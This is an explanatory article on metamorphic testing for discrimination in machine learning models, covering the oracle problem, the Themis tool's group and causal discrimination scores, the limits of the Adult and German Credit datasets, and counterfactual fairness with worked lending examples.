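# Metamorphic testing for fairness in machine learning

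## Testing a model when the right answer is unknown

Metamorphic testing checks a computer program by running it on two or more related inputs and comparing the outputs. The tester needs to know how the outputs should relate to one another, but not the right output for any single input. Software engineers developed the method in the late 1990s for conventional programs such as search routines and equation solvers. Since about 2017, researchers have also used it to look for discrimination in machine learning models, which learn their decision rules from example data. The tester usually takes a person's record, such as a loan application, and changes a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, race or age that should not affect the decision in the task at hand. If the model makes a different decision on the changed record, that is a sign of discrimination.

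### The oracle problem

Testing a program means running it and judging its output against a standard. Software engineers call the source of that standard a test oracle. For a payroll program, it might be a clerk with a calculator. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues also define an ideal oracle, the ground truth, which is always right but which nobody can consult except in trivial cases. According to Liu, Kuo and colleagues in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, the oracle problem arises when no oracle exists or when using one takes too many resources. For example, to confirm directly that a route planner has found the shortest route through a large network, a tester would have to list every possible route, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the size of the network.

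The problem is severe for learned models. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Learning Testing* that people build these systems to answer questions that have no answer yet, and that the decision logic comes from the training data. So testers usually have no specification to check the model against. Instead, they have labelled data, which consists of examples for which somebody has recorded the correct answer, or label.

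Labels cost money, and for some systems no budget would buy enough of them. A request to a large language model can have many acceptable answers. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* that labelling by hand does not keep up with the volume and variety of inputs these models receive.

In lending, hiring and criminal justice, the label is often missing because the decision determines whether anyone learns the right answer. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that this can badly mislead an audit. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, all of whom would repay, and the bank approves 90 of the men and 50 of the women. The approval rate for creditworthy applicants is 40 percentage points higher for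 men. But the bank has repayment records only for the people it approved, and among them the approval rate is by definition 100% for both sexes. The measured gap is therefore zero, and would be zero whatever number of men and women the bank had approved.

An auditor might fill in the missing outcomes with predicted labels. Valdrighi and colleagues show that this adds an error to the estimated gap between two groups' repayment rates. Each group contributes its refusal rate times the average prediction error for its refused members. If the bank refuses half the women, and the predictor understates refused women's repayment by 10 points but is accurate for refused men, the estimated gap is off by 5 points. The auditor can't measure the prediction error directly because the refused applicants' outcomes are missing, but can estimate it from accepted applicants who resemble them, if there are any.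 *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that if a kind of person never had any chance of receiving a given decision, the data contain no information about its effect on them. Missing outcomes also make accuracy hard to measure. In the bail example from *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), accuracy computed from observed outcomes may be too high if the defendants who stayed in jail would not have reoffended.

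Labels can also be present but wrong. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) considers a bank whose records show different repayment rates for men and women. The bank cannot tell from the data alone whether this reflects a real difference in creditworthiness or easier conditions for men, for instance if clerks are less lenient towards women about the repayment deadline. In the latter case, the records are a skewed measure of creditworthiness.

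When the labels used to check a model are biased, the model can look fairer as it gets worse. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested models that trace the outlines of objects in pictures, using deliberately corrupted labels and keeping a clean set for comparison. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, raising the corruption setting from 50% to 75% reduced the apparent performance gap between subgroups from 11.4% to 10.0%, but the gap measured against the clean labels rose from 5.5% to 17.0%. This is called the "biased ruler effect", and outside an experiment there is no clean set to reveal it. Biased labels also do harm in training. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports that, in its tests, wrongly marking some of a disadvantaged group's positive cases as negative hurt that group considerably more than leaving its members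 out of the training data did.

### Metamorphic relations

The standard example of how to get around this problem is a program that computes sines. Suppose a tester wants to check its answer for x = 1.2 but has no trusted second program to compare it with. The tester does know that sin(π − x) = sin x for every x, so they run the program on 1.2 and then on π − 1.2, which is about 1.9416. If the outputs are 0.9320 and 0.9311, the tester can tell that the program has a fault without knowing the sine of 1.2.

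Here, 1.2 is called the source input and π − 1.2 the follow-up input. The equation is the metamorphic relation, which links a change in the input to the change, or lack of change, that the tester expects in the output. A pair of inputs whose outputs break the relation is a violation. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2018) gives a broader, formal definition. For a function f from inputs X to outputs Y, a metamorphic relation is a subset R of Xⁿ × Yⁿ, with n at least 2, that contains every permitted combination of n related inputs and their n correct outputs. The fact that sines lie between −1 and 1 is not a metamorphic relation, because it concerns one input at a time.

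The relation can be something other than equality. If a database query asks for records that meet any of several conditions, and the tester deletes one condition, the new result should be a subset of the old one. The tester can also choose the follow-up input based on the first output. If a program returns a route from a to b as the shortest, the tester can pick a stop c on that route and ask for the shortest routes from a to c and from c to b. Their lengths must add up to the length of the original route.

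The method goes back to *Metamorphic Testing*, a 1998 technical report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They objected that testers studied the runs that exposed errors and discarded the runs that came out right, although a correct output may still hold information about where an error could be. One of their examples is a program that looks up a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list, with a small mistake that makes it skip an entry after some of the splits. When the program searches for 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, it correctly finds it in sixth place. From this result they derive two further tests, searches for the neighbours 18 and 40, which should be in fifth and seventh place. The faulty program finds neither of them.

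A metamorphic relation is a necessary property of a correct program, so breaking it reveals a fault, but satisfying it proves very little. For example, a program that returns 0 for every angle satisfies sin(π − x) = sin x. A run with no violations also covers only the inputs that the tester tried. Testing several relations together works better. According to the 2018 review by Chen and colleagues, Liu and colleagues studied six programs and found that, on average, three to six diverse relations revealed at least 90% of the faults that a full oracle could detect. That is encouraging for conventional software, where the researchers planted the faults and a correct version of the program existed. It is probably weak evidence about fairness testing, where there is no correct version to compare with.

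A violation also leaves something open. It shows that at least one of the outputs is wrong, and does not show which.

### One applicant, two records

Suppose a model refuses a $10,000 loan to a 34-year-old woman who earns $48,000 a year and has been in the same job for six years. A tester copies her record, changes only the sex from "female" to "male", and runs the model again. This time the model approves the loan. Nobody knows whether the woman would have repaid, but the test doesn't require that information, so it would work just as well with an invented applicant.

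To state the relation exactly, write an input as x = (u, a), where u stands for all the unprotected features and a for the protected attribute. Let x′ = (u, a′) be an input with the same u and a different a′. The relation is then

f(x) = f(x′) for every u and every pair of different values a and a′.

The invariance relation requires a model's output to stay the same when only the protected attribute changes. An input that violates this relation is a discriminatory instance, and the share of such inputs is the causal discrimination score. For models that return a number, such as an interest rate, exact equality is usually too strict, so testers require only that the difference between the two outputs, |f(x) − f(x′)|, stay below a chosen threshold. The relation also assumes that it makes sense to change the protected attribute while holding the other attributes fixed. Counterfactual fairness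 is a more demanding criterion, under which testers also change everything the protected attribute causes.

Trigonometry guarantees that sin(π − x) = sin x, but no theorem guarantees that a learned model will ignore sex. If the past decisions in the training data favoured men, a learning algorithm that works exactly as its designers intended may well produce a model that favours men. The closest precedent in the older literature is a case in the 2018 review by Chen and colleagues. Testers of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new item by looking at the most similar known items, found that the order of the class labels could change the result. Users had expected the order not to matter, but the algorithm itself lacks that invariance, so the code was not at fault. The review treats relations based on users' expectations as legitimate and describes testing them as validation, which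 checks that people have built the right product, rather than verification, which checks that they have built it correctly.

Testing a fairness relation is a form of validation, because a violation shows that the model fails a requirement people have placed on it. Someone has to be able to defend that requirement. It is easy enough to defend requiring that a loan model's predictions not change with the applicant's sex, but a model that estimates the risk of ovarian cancer would be defective if its predictions did not respond to sex.

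In fairness testing too, a violation reveals a fault, but satisfying the relation does not show that the model is correct. A model that refuses every applicant, for example, satisfies the invariance relation. When a model breaks the relation, as with the applicant above, the test does not show whether the bank should have approved the woman or refused the man.

### Individual and group fairness

The invariance relation is a form of individual fairness, which requires a model to treat similar individuals similarly. A general version measures the distance between people and the distance between the model's outputs, and requires that the outputs for two people be no further apart than the people are. It becomes the invariance relation when two people who differ only in the protected attribute are assigned a distance of zero. Group fairness requires some rate, such as the approval rate, to be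 equal for men and women or for different racial groups. The table gives three common group measures, following *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 100 papers. (Its lead author is Zhenpeng Chen, not the T. Y. Chen of the 1998 report.) Here A is the protected attribute, Ŷ is the model's decision and Y is the true outcome, with 1 as the favourable value of both Ŷ and Y.

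| Measure | What must be equal for any two groups | Needs true labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | P(Ŷ = 1 given A), the rate of favourable decisions | No |
| Equal opportunity | P(Ŷ = 1 given A and Y = 1), the rate of favourable decisions among those who merit one | Yes |
| Equalized odds | The same rate among those with Y = 1, and also among those with Y = 0 | Yes |

The last column matters because Y can be missing or distorted. Equal opportunity and equalized odds measure how the model treats people who would in fact repay, so any such problem in the repayment record affects them. The misleading zero in the example of the 200 applicants was an equal-opportunity figure. Statistical parity needs only each applicant's group and the decision, which a lender has even for the people it refused. However, it cannot distinguish a gap between groups that comes from prejudice from one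 that comes from real differences in the applicants' finances.

Equal approval rates can also hide unequal treatment. For example, a model might receive applications from ten men and ten women with the same ten incomes, and approve the five highest-earning men and the five lowest-earning women. Both groups have an approval rate of 50%, so statistical parity holds, but changing the recorded sex reverses the decision for all twenty people. A model can also satisfy the invariance relation for every applicant and still approve far more men than women, if it bases its decisions on income and the men who apply have higher incomes.

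Chen and colleagues find that testers use two kinds of oracle for fairness, which correspond roughly to this division. One is the metamorphic relation. Most of the test generators in the survey check some version of the invariance relation, under the name "causal fairness". A few relations leave the protected attribute unchanged. For example, a tester can test group fairness by adding noise to speech recordings and checking whether recognition errors increase more for one group of speakers than for another.

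The other kind of oracle is based on a statistical measurement, such as the difference between two groups' approval rates. According to the survey, the measurement is not an oracle by itself, because someone still has to decide how large a difference is acceptable. Requiring a difference of exactly zero would be too strict, and engineers have no agreed way to set the limit. They also have to choose the measure, and a single IBM toolkit offers more than 70. Some researchers replace the fixed limit with a significance test, which estimates how often a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear by chance if the model treated both groups alike.

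For yes-or-no decisions, the invariance relation needs no such limit, because a single changed decision violates it. A model that changes one decision in a million therefore fails the test, as does a model that changes half of them, so testers usually also measure how often violations occur.

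## Causal discrimination: how often changing the attribute changes the decision

*Fairness Testing: Testing Software for Discrimination* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) describes Themis, the first tool to generate tests automatically and measure how often a program violates the invariance relation. A user gives Themis a program that makes yes-or-no decisions and a list of the attributes the program accepts. Themis generates artificial applicants, runs the program on them and estimates how strongly the decisions depend on the attributes the user wants to test. It doesn't inspect the program's code, so it works on hand-written rules as well as learned models.

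### The group score and the causal score

Themis measures two scores. Both cover the full input domain, which contains every possible combination of attribute values exactly once.

The group discrimination score is the largest difference between groups in the rate of favourable outputs. If a program approves 23% of green applicants and 65% of purple ones (the paper uses invented races), its group score on race is 42%. A user can also test several attributes together, with each combination of values forming a group. Two races and two age bands give four groups, and the score is the highest of the four approval rates minus the lowest.

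The causal discrimination score is the share of inputs that are discriminatory instances. When the user tests several attributes together, an input counts if changing one or more of them changes the output.

The two scores can be at opposite extremes, as they would be for the earlier model that approved high-earning men and low-earning women. A program that approves only green applicants with high savings and purple applicants with low savings has a causal score of 100%, because changing any applicant's race changes the decision. If half of the applicants of each race have high savings, its group score is 0, because it approves the same share of each race.

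Angell, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Themis*, which presents a second version of the tool, test a small loan program with the same flaw. It makes these decisions:

| Race | Income up to $50,000 | $50,000 to $100,000 | Above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green or orange | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| Any other | Approve | Refuse | Approve |

If the three income brackets are equally common, the program approves two thirds of every race, and the group score on race is 0. Race changes the decision in two of the three brackets, so the causal score should be about 66.7%. Themis estimated it at 66.9%.

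The same program had a group score of 50.4% on income, because it approved everyone in the top bracket and about half of the applicants in the middle one. Angell and colleagues point out that a bank may want this difference. Neither score measures whether an attribute should affect the decision, so the user has to decide which attributes to test.

### Apparent discrimination

The full input domain includes people who will never apply for a loan, and some who could not exist. If the program accepts age, education and occupation as separate attributes, the domain contains a 17-year-old surgeon with only a preschool education, who counts as much as a typical applicant. Galhotra and colleagues therefore also define apparent discrimination, the group or causal score measured on only part of the domain, such as a bank's own customers.

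The apparent causal score can be higher or lower than the full one. Suppose a program considers race in only one of ten income brackets, where changing an applicant's race always changes the decision. Its causal score on the full domain is 10%. If 40% of a bank's applicants fall in that bracket, the apparent score is 40%, and if none do, it is 0%. In the second case, the rule affects none of the bank's current applicants, but it might affect future ones. Galhotra and colleagues argue for also testing the full domain because testing only realistic inputs can miss a dependence in the program.

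The choice of domain affects the group score in another way. On the full domain, every age group contains the same mix of incomes, so a program that uses only income has a group score of 0 on age. Among real applicants, older people may have higher incomes, in which case the program will approve a larger share of them and the apparent group score will be above 0. Galhotra and colleagues give the example of the software Amazon used in 2016 to choose which areas would get free same-day delivery. The software did not use race, but it left out minority neighbourhoods because race was correlated with the features it did use.

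To measure apparent discrimination, a user has to supply either a set of test inputs or a description of how often each kind of input occurs in practice. Themis gives no margin of error for the result, because its accuracy depends on how closely the user's inputs or description match the real applicants. Galhotra and colleagues did not test this option in their experiments, so their results below are all for the full domain.

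### Estimating the causal score

Even a modest program has far too many possible inputs to run them all, so Themis takes a random sample. The user writes a schema, which lists each attribute and the values it can take, and chooses a confidence level and an acceptable margin of error. Themis accepts only attributes with a fixed list of values. Numbers such as age have to go into bands, which means that a difference in treatment within a band will escape the test. To estimate the causal score, Themis then repeats these steps:

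1. It draws a source input by picking a value for each attribute at random from the schema, with every value equally likely, and runs the program on it.
2. It creates follow-up inputs by keeping the unprotected features fixed and going through all the other values of the protected attribute. When the output for one of them differs from the first output, it counts the source input as a discriminatory instance and skips the remaining follow-ups.
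3. It calculates p, the share of discriminatory instances among the r source inputs so far.
4. Once r has passed a set minimum, it calculates the margin of error, z·√(p(1−p)/r), and stops if this is below the margin that the user chose. The value of z depends on the confidence level and is 1.96 for 95% and 2.58 for 99%.

Themis estimates the group score in a similar way, except that it fixes the protected attribute at each of its values in turn and estimates a separate approval rate for each group. It also caches every output, so it never runs the program twice on the same input. For example, it can reuse runs from the group score for the causal score, and runs from a test on race for a test on race and age.

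Rearranging the formula gives the number of source inputs that a test needs. For a margin of error ε, Themis can stop when

r > z²·p(1−p)/ε².

At 99% confidence, with a margin of 0.05 and a score of p = 0.11, the formula gives about 260 source inputs. If the protected attribute is sex, with two values, the test takes at most 520 runs. The worst case is a score of 50%, which needs about 660 source inputs. The size of the input domain does not appear in the formula, so a program with twenty attributes needs no more source inputs than a program with five. With a margin of 0.05, a measured score of 11% is compatible with a true score anywhere from 6% to 16%. Cutting the margin to 0.01 multiplies the number of source inputs by 25, to about 6,500.

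The formula breaks down when Themis has seen no violations. Then p = 0, and the margin of error is also 0, whatever the value of r. Themis will stop as soon as it reaches the minimum sample and report a score of zero, apparently with perfect certainty. A sounder bound comes from asking how large the true score q could be without the sample being a surprising piece of luck. The probability that r random source inputs contain no discriminatory instance is (1 − q)^r. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for q gives approximately

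q = 3/r,

which is the upper bound at 95% confidence. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that never occurred in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise such trials, recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns that seeing no cases does not show that a treatment is harmless. At 99% confidence the bound is about 4.6/r. So if Themis finds no violations among 260 source inputs, the true score could still be as high as 1.8%. For a lender with 100,000 applications a year, that would be 1,800 people, if its applicants resembled the random ones. To bring the bound down to 0.1% at 95% confidence, a tester needs 3,000 source inputs without a violation.

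The formula is also too optimistic when violations are merely rare. After one violation in 100 source inputs, it gives an upper limit of about 3.6% at 99% confidence, but an exact calculation gives about 7.2%. Checking the margin after every input makes this slightly worse, because a run that happens to find few violations at first will stop early. Testers can avoid these errors by fixing a large sample size in advance and calculating an exact interval at the end.

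Random sampling suits Themis because Themis estimates a rate. A tester who only wants examples of violations can find them faster with the later tools that search for them.

### Testing every set of attributes

If a user doesn't know in advance which attributes to worry about, Themis can also search for every set of attributes on which a program's score exceeds some threshold. However, the number of possible sets doubles with each added attribute, so a program with 13 attributes has 8,191 and one with 20 has more than a million.

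Most of this work is unnecessary, because neither score can fall when the user adds an attribute to the set. For the causal score, suppose changing an applicant's race reverses the decision. A tester who may change race, age or both can still change race alone, so every discriminatory instance for race is also one for race and age.

Adding an attribute to the group score splits each group into smaller ones. If a program approves 65% of purple applicants, and that group is half younger and half older people, the approval rates for the two halves must average 65%. They might be 50% and 80%, or both 65%, but at least one is 65% or more. Likewise, if the program approves 23% of green applicants, at least one of the two age groups among them has a rate of 23% or less. The gap between the highest and lowest rates therefore can't shrink when the groups are split.

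Themis uses this to prune its search. It tests single attributes first, then pairs, then sets of three, and so on. Once a set exceeds the threshold, it skips every larger set that contains it, because those must exceed the threshold too. If one attribute out of 13 exceeds the threshold by itself, Themis can skip 4,095 of the 8,191 sets. This reasoning holds for the true scores, but Themis works with estimates, so an estimate that exceeds the threshold by chance can lead it to skip sets it should have tested.

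Galhotra and colleagues counted the runs Themis needed with and without pruning, for a threshold of 75%, 99% confidence and a margin of 0.05. Pruning reduced the number by a factor of 2,849 on average for group scores and 148 for causal scores. A few very large reductions dominate these averages. The geometric means, which are less sensitive to extremes, are 151 and 26.4. Pruning cut the runs from 6,123,000 to 461 for one system, but only from 7,730,120 to 5,160,125 for an ordinary logistic regression.

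This unevenness arises because Themis can prune only after it has found a set above the threshold. It therefore needs fewer tests for a program that discriminates heavily than for one that hardly discriminates. Lowering the threshold also reduces the number of tests. For one system trained on credit data, Themis needed 3,413 tests at a threshold of 70% and only 10 at 60%. Pruning doesn't help a user who only wants the score for a single attribute, such as sex.

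Galhotra and colleagues also prove that the causal score for a set of attributes is always at least as large as the group score for the same set. To see why, let f be 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and let a and b be the groups with the highest and lowest approval rates. On the full domain, both groups contain exactly the same combinations of unprotected features u, so the tester can match each member of one group with a twin in the other. Then

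rate(a) − rate(b) = average over u of [f(u, a) − f(u, b)] ≤ share of u for which f(u, a) ≠ f(u, b).

The left side is the group score. The right side cannot exceed the causal score, because every u it counts belongs to a discriminatory instance. The two sides are equal if every change of decision favours group a. If some changes favour group b, they offset those favouring group a in the average, as they did for the green and purple savers. The proof depends on the matching twins, so it requires every combination of features to be equally likely. It fails when features are correlated with the protected attribute, as they are among real applicants.

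### Twenty systems and two datasets

Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 system instances, each a learning method trained on a particular dataset with particular settings. Twelve came from four methods that other researchers had designed to avoid discrimination, and eight came from four ordinary methods. They trained the instances on two datasets that also appear in much of the later work on fairness testing.

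The first dataset is the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), which describes 48,842 people who answered a US census survey in March 1994. It has 14 features, such as age, education, occupation, race and sex, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The second is the same repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), which describes 1,000 bank customers with 20 features and labels each as a good or bad credit risk. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of 558 articles, found that Adult was the most popular dataset in algorithmic fairness research, with 118 uses, and German Credit was third, with 35.

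The table shows some of the scores on Adult. The paper speaks of gender, but the attribute in the data is sex.

| System, and the attribute it was meant to be fair on | Tested on | Group score | Causal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, sex | Sex | 0.52% | 11.27% |
| Decision tree, sex | Race | 36.55% | 38.40% |
| Naive Bayes, race | Race | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| Naive Bayes, race | Sex | 35.20% | 34.50% |
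| Logistic regression, race | Sex | 8.90% | 7.20% |
| Ordinary logistic regression, none | Race | 0.02% | 2.80% |

The decision tree, which sorts people by a series of questions about their features, is the clearest case of what a group score can miss. Its designers changed how it chooses questions so that the answers would reveal less about a person's sex. The group score of 0.52% suggests that this worked, but changing the recorded sex still changed the prediction for 11.27% of inputs. The changes nearly cancelled out in the group score because, as calculated from the two scores, one sex received the better prediction in about 5.9% of the combinations of other features and the other sex did in about 5.4%.

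On race, the same tree had a causal score of 38.40%, and its group score was nearly as large at 36.55%, so almost all the changes favoured the same race. The naive Bayes system, which weighs each feature as separate evidence, had the reverse problem. It was trained to be fair on race and hardly depended on it, but its scores on sex were around 35%. Galhotra and colleagues conclude that avoiding discrimination on one attribute may create it on another. They also found that, apart from logistic regression, the ordinary methods typically discriminated less than the ones designed to be fair.

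These comparisons need some caution because the fair methods aimed to reduce differences between groups of people like those in the data, whereas Themis tested them on random combinations of features. A tree that behaves erratically on unlikely combinations may still treat likely ones consistently, and checking this would have required an apparent score. Galhotra and colleagues also wrote their own version of the decision tree because the original code was unavailable, although they checked that its results agreed with the published ones.

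### Why sets of attributes score so high

The paper's most striking scores are for combinations of attributes. The decision tree in the first row of the table scored 77.2% for sex, marital status and race, and one of the ordinary systems scored 98.1% for country of birth and race.

Scores like these are high partly because the causal score counts an input as a discriminatory instance if even one alternative gives a different output. Adult lists 41 countries and five races, or 205 combinations, so Themis can compare each source input with up to 204 alternatives. If each alternative had a 2% chance of changing the decision, independently of the others, the score would be 1 − 0.98²⁰⁴, or about 98.4%. With the same 2% chance, a test on sex, which has one alternative, would give a score of 2%.

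A program can have a causal score of 100% even if it discriminates against only one small group. Suppose a program approves everybody except people of one race from one country. It refuses only one in 205 inputs, about 0.5%. But changing any approved applicant's country and race to that combination leads to a refusal, so the causal score for the pair is 100%. The causal score for race alone is only 2.4%, because race matters in just one of the 41 countries. The score of 100% is a correct warning that the program treats one group terribly, but it does not mean that the program treats every applicant badly, or that most applicants would get a different decision if they belonged to another typical group.

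A set's score should therefore be compared with the scores of its members. Galhotra and colleagues contrast the decision tree's 77.2% with its score of about 11% on sex alone, and infer that the tree achieved overall fairness by discriminating severely within certain groups. But in the same experiment the tree also scored about 36% on marital status alone and about 37% on race alone. Adding those two attributes to sex was bound to raise the score to at least 37%, even if sex had no effect in any subgroup.

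The 98.1% for country and race is harder to interpret. The same system had a causal score of only 0.05% for race alone. With 41 countries, race could then change the decision in at least one country for at most 41 × 0.05%, or about 2%, of the combinations of the remaining features. Country would have to account for nearly all of the 98.1% and would score about 96% alone, but then the search should have reported country and skipped the pair. At least one of the estimates is probably wrong, so the 98.1% is poor evidence of racial discrimination.

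### When the causal score comes out lower

The causal score is smaller than the group score in seven of the published pairs, although the theorem implies that it cannot be. The logistic regression in the table, for instance, has a group score of 8.90% on sex and a causal score of 7.20%. Galhotra and colleagues do not comment on the discrepancy. The most likely explanation is sampling error, since the theorem applies to the true scores and Themis estimates each score from a different random sample.

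Chance also affects the two estimates differently. Take a program that ignores sex and approves half of all inputs. Changing sex never alters its decision, so its measured causal score is exactly 0. To measure the group score, Themis draws one random sample of men and another of women. With about 660 inputs in each, the two approval rates will differ by around 2 percentage points on average, by chance alone. The score is the higher rate minus the lower one, so it is never negative, and these differences don't average out to zero over repeated runs. Comparing more groups raises the measured group score further, because an unusually high or low rate becomes more likely.

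The paper gives the decision tree's causal score on race as 38.40% in one place and 36.6% in another. This difference of 1.8 points is a rough indication of how large the errors are, and it is slightly larger than any of the seven reversals. A tester could remove the reversals by using the same source inputs for both scores, so that every man in the sample is matched with an otherwise identical woman, because the inequality would then hold within the sample itself.

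### What the datasets can support

A high causal score on Adult shows that a program uses a person's sex or race to guess their income. Nobody gains or loses anything by that guess, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* describes the task as contrived. Using sex can also make the guess more accurate. According to *Retiring Adult* (2021), which offers newer census data as a replacement, an income of $50,000 in 1994 was at the 76th percentile overall, but at the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. The requirement that sex make no difference is easier to defend when a lender or employer acts on the prediction.

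The $50,000 income threshold also affects comparisons between fairness methods. *Retiring Adult* reconstructed the data with exact incomes and moved the threshold between $6,000 and $70,000. Equalizing approval rates across groups reduced accuracy considerably more at thresholds near $25,000, close to the median income at the time, than near $50,000. A method that loses little accuracy on the standard version of Adult may therefore lose much more at another threshold.

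German Credit, which records loans from 1973 to 1975, has a more realistic task but a worse flaw. It combines sex and marital status in a single attribute, and Galhotra and colleagues note that this is the attribute they call gender. According to *South German Credit* (2019), the repository's corrected version of the dataset, one code covers both women who are or have been married and single men. The original description had assigned that code to women only. Nobody can recover the customers' sex from the data, so a "gender" score on German Credit measures how much a program depends on a code that mixes the sexes.

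The same problem affects Verma and Rubin's (2018) independent use of the causal score in *Fairness Definitions Explained*. They trained a logistic regression on German Credit and tested it on the customers in the data instead of random inputs, so their result is an apparent causal score. For each married or divorced customer, they created an otherwise identical one of the opposite sex. The predicted credit rating changed for 8.8% of these customers. The model predicted good ratings for 81% of the men and 75% of the women, a group difference of 6 percentage points.

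Their model shows how much the recoding matters. It gave the code for married or divorced women a weight of −0.08, compared with −0.04 for married men and −0.14 for divorced men. Changing a woman's record to that of a married man therefore raises her score slightly, and changing it to that of a divorced man lowers it. The direction of the supposed sex discrimination depends on which man the tester compares her with. Some of the records labelled as women's also belonged to single men.

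Verma and Rubin then trained the model again without the combined attribute, and none of the ratings changed. A model that never receives a person's sex must give the same rating to two records that differ only in sex, whatever it has learned from the other features. The result therefore does not show that no other feature was acting as a proxy (an unprotected feature that carries information about a protected attribute), though Verma and Rubin took it as a sign of this. If women in the data had shorter periods of employment, the model could penalise short employment and so give women worse ratings, and its causal score on sex would still be zero.

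## Changing the attribute alone, or also what depends on it

Themis changes the protected attribute and leaves the rest of the record alone. In the Adult dataset, this can turn a married man into a woman whose record still lists her as a husband. A tester might reasonably want "husband" to become "wife" as well. By the same reasoning, if women in the data have spent less time in their jobs because they more often took breaks to raise children, perhaps the female version of a man's record should also show fewer years in the job. How far to go depends on what the tester means by equal treatment, and researchers use at least four definitions that are easy to confuse.

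### Four definitions

Fairness through unawareness requires that a model not use the protected attribute explicitly. The model is then a function f(u) of the unprotected features u, so two people with the same u always get the same output. Anyone can check the requirement by reading the list of features. Its weakness is that other features can act as proxies for the missing attribute, as Kusner, Loftus and colleagues point out in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017).

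Fairness through awareness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, is the general form of individual fairness, based on distances. With d for the distance between two people and D for the distance between their outputs, the requirement is

D(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ d(x₁, x₂) for every pair of people x₁ and x₂.

Someone has to choose d, and may take the protected attribute into account in doing so.

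A model is free of causal discrimination exactly when it satisfies the invariance relation f(u, a) = f(u, a′) for every u. Every unaware model satisfies this relation, and so does a model that receives a person's sex but ignores it.

Counterfactual fairness requires that a prediction stay the same had the person belonged to another group, with everything the attribute causes changed too. Kusner and colleagues define it, in slightly simplified notation, as

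P(Ŷ(a) = y given u, a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y given u, a)

for every output y and every possible value a′. Here Ŷ(a′) is the prediction the person would have received if the attribute had been a′. Both sides are conditional on the same actual record, because the comparison is between two versions of one person. The definition uses probabilities because the record may not settle exactly what the other version would look like.

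The two approaches can give different results for the 34-year-old woman described earlier, who earns $48,000 and has been in the same job for six years. Suppose a lender refuses her because it approves only people who earn at least $50,000.

The rule does not use sex, so it satisfies fairness through unawareness. Changing her recorded sex leaves her income at $48,000 and the decision unchanged, so she is not a discriminatory instance. Whether the rule satisfies fairness through awareness depends on the distance measure d. A man who earns $52,000 gets the loan and she does not, so the distance between their outputs is 1, and the rule passes only if d also puts them at least 1 apart. If d counts every $10,000 of income as a distance of 1, they are only 0.4 apart and the rule fails. A hard cutoff fails under any measure that treats incomes of $49,999 and $50,001 as nearly the same. Counterfactual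 fairness is harder to test, because the tester first has to find out what she would have earned as a man.

### Computing the counterfactual record

The calculation needs a causal model, which consists of a diagram showing what causes what and an equation for each feature. Here is a small invented one:

```
sex ───→ years in job ───→ income
               ↑              ↑
               b₁             b₂
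```

The background variables b₁ and b₂ stand for everything else that affects a person's time in the job and income, such as ambition or luck. Nobody observes them, and the model assumes that sex does not cause them. With a = 0 for a woman and a = 1 for a man, let the equations be

years in job = 5 + 2a + b₁

income = $33,000 + $2,000 × (years in job) + b₂.

Kusner and colleagues use a three-step procedure from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who named the steps abduction, action and prediction. For this applicant they work as follows:

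1. Infer the background variables from the actual record. She has been in her job for six years, so b₁ = 6 − 5 = 1. She earns $48,000, so b₂ = $48,000 − $33,000 − $12,000 = $3,000.
2. Set the protected attribute to its new value, a = 1, and keep b₁ and b₂ as they are.
3. Recompute everything the attribute causes. Her years in the job become 5 + 2 + 1 = 8, and her income becomes $33,000 + $16,000 + $3,000 = $52,000.

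Her age stays at 34 because sex does not cause it. The follow-up input is therefore a 34-year-old man with eight years in his job and an income of $52,000. The lender approves him, so the rule violates counterfactual fairness.

Suppose the lender responds by lowering the cutoff for women to $46,000. In this model, the male version of any woman earns exactly $4,000 more than she does, so both versions always get the same decision. But the lender now uses sex to make its decisions, and it approves a woman earning $48,000 while rejecting an otherwise identical man.

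| Definition | One cutoff of $50,000 | $46,000 for women, $50,000 for men |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness through unawareness | Satisfied | Violated |
| Fairness through awareness | Depends on the distance chosen | Depends on the distance chosen |
| No causal discrimination | Satisfied | Violated |
| Counterfactual fairness | Violated | Satisfied |

Neither the invariance relation nor counterfactual fairness implies the other, and here they lead to opposite rules. The same conflict arises in an example from Kusner and colleagues, in which a car insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of a certain race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that looks only at the colour of the car will overcharge them, although it satisfies fairness through unawareness. In a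 linear model, the insurer can correct this by also using race. If the preference for red cars is x = αa + βb, where a is race and b is aggressiveness, then b = (x − αa)/β, so a regression on colour and race together recovers aggressiveness. A tester who changed only the race in the record, and left the car red, would report the corrected predictor as discriminatory.

Fairness through awareness can agree with either criterion, depending on the choice of distance d. It becomes the invariance relation if d ignores the protected attribute. Chen and colleagues explain that it becomes counterfactual fairness if d treats a person and their counterfactual version as alike.

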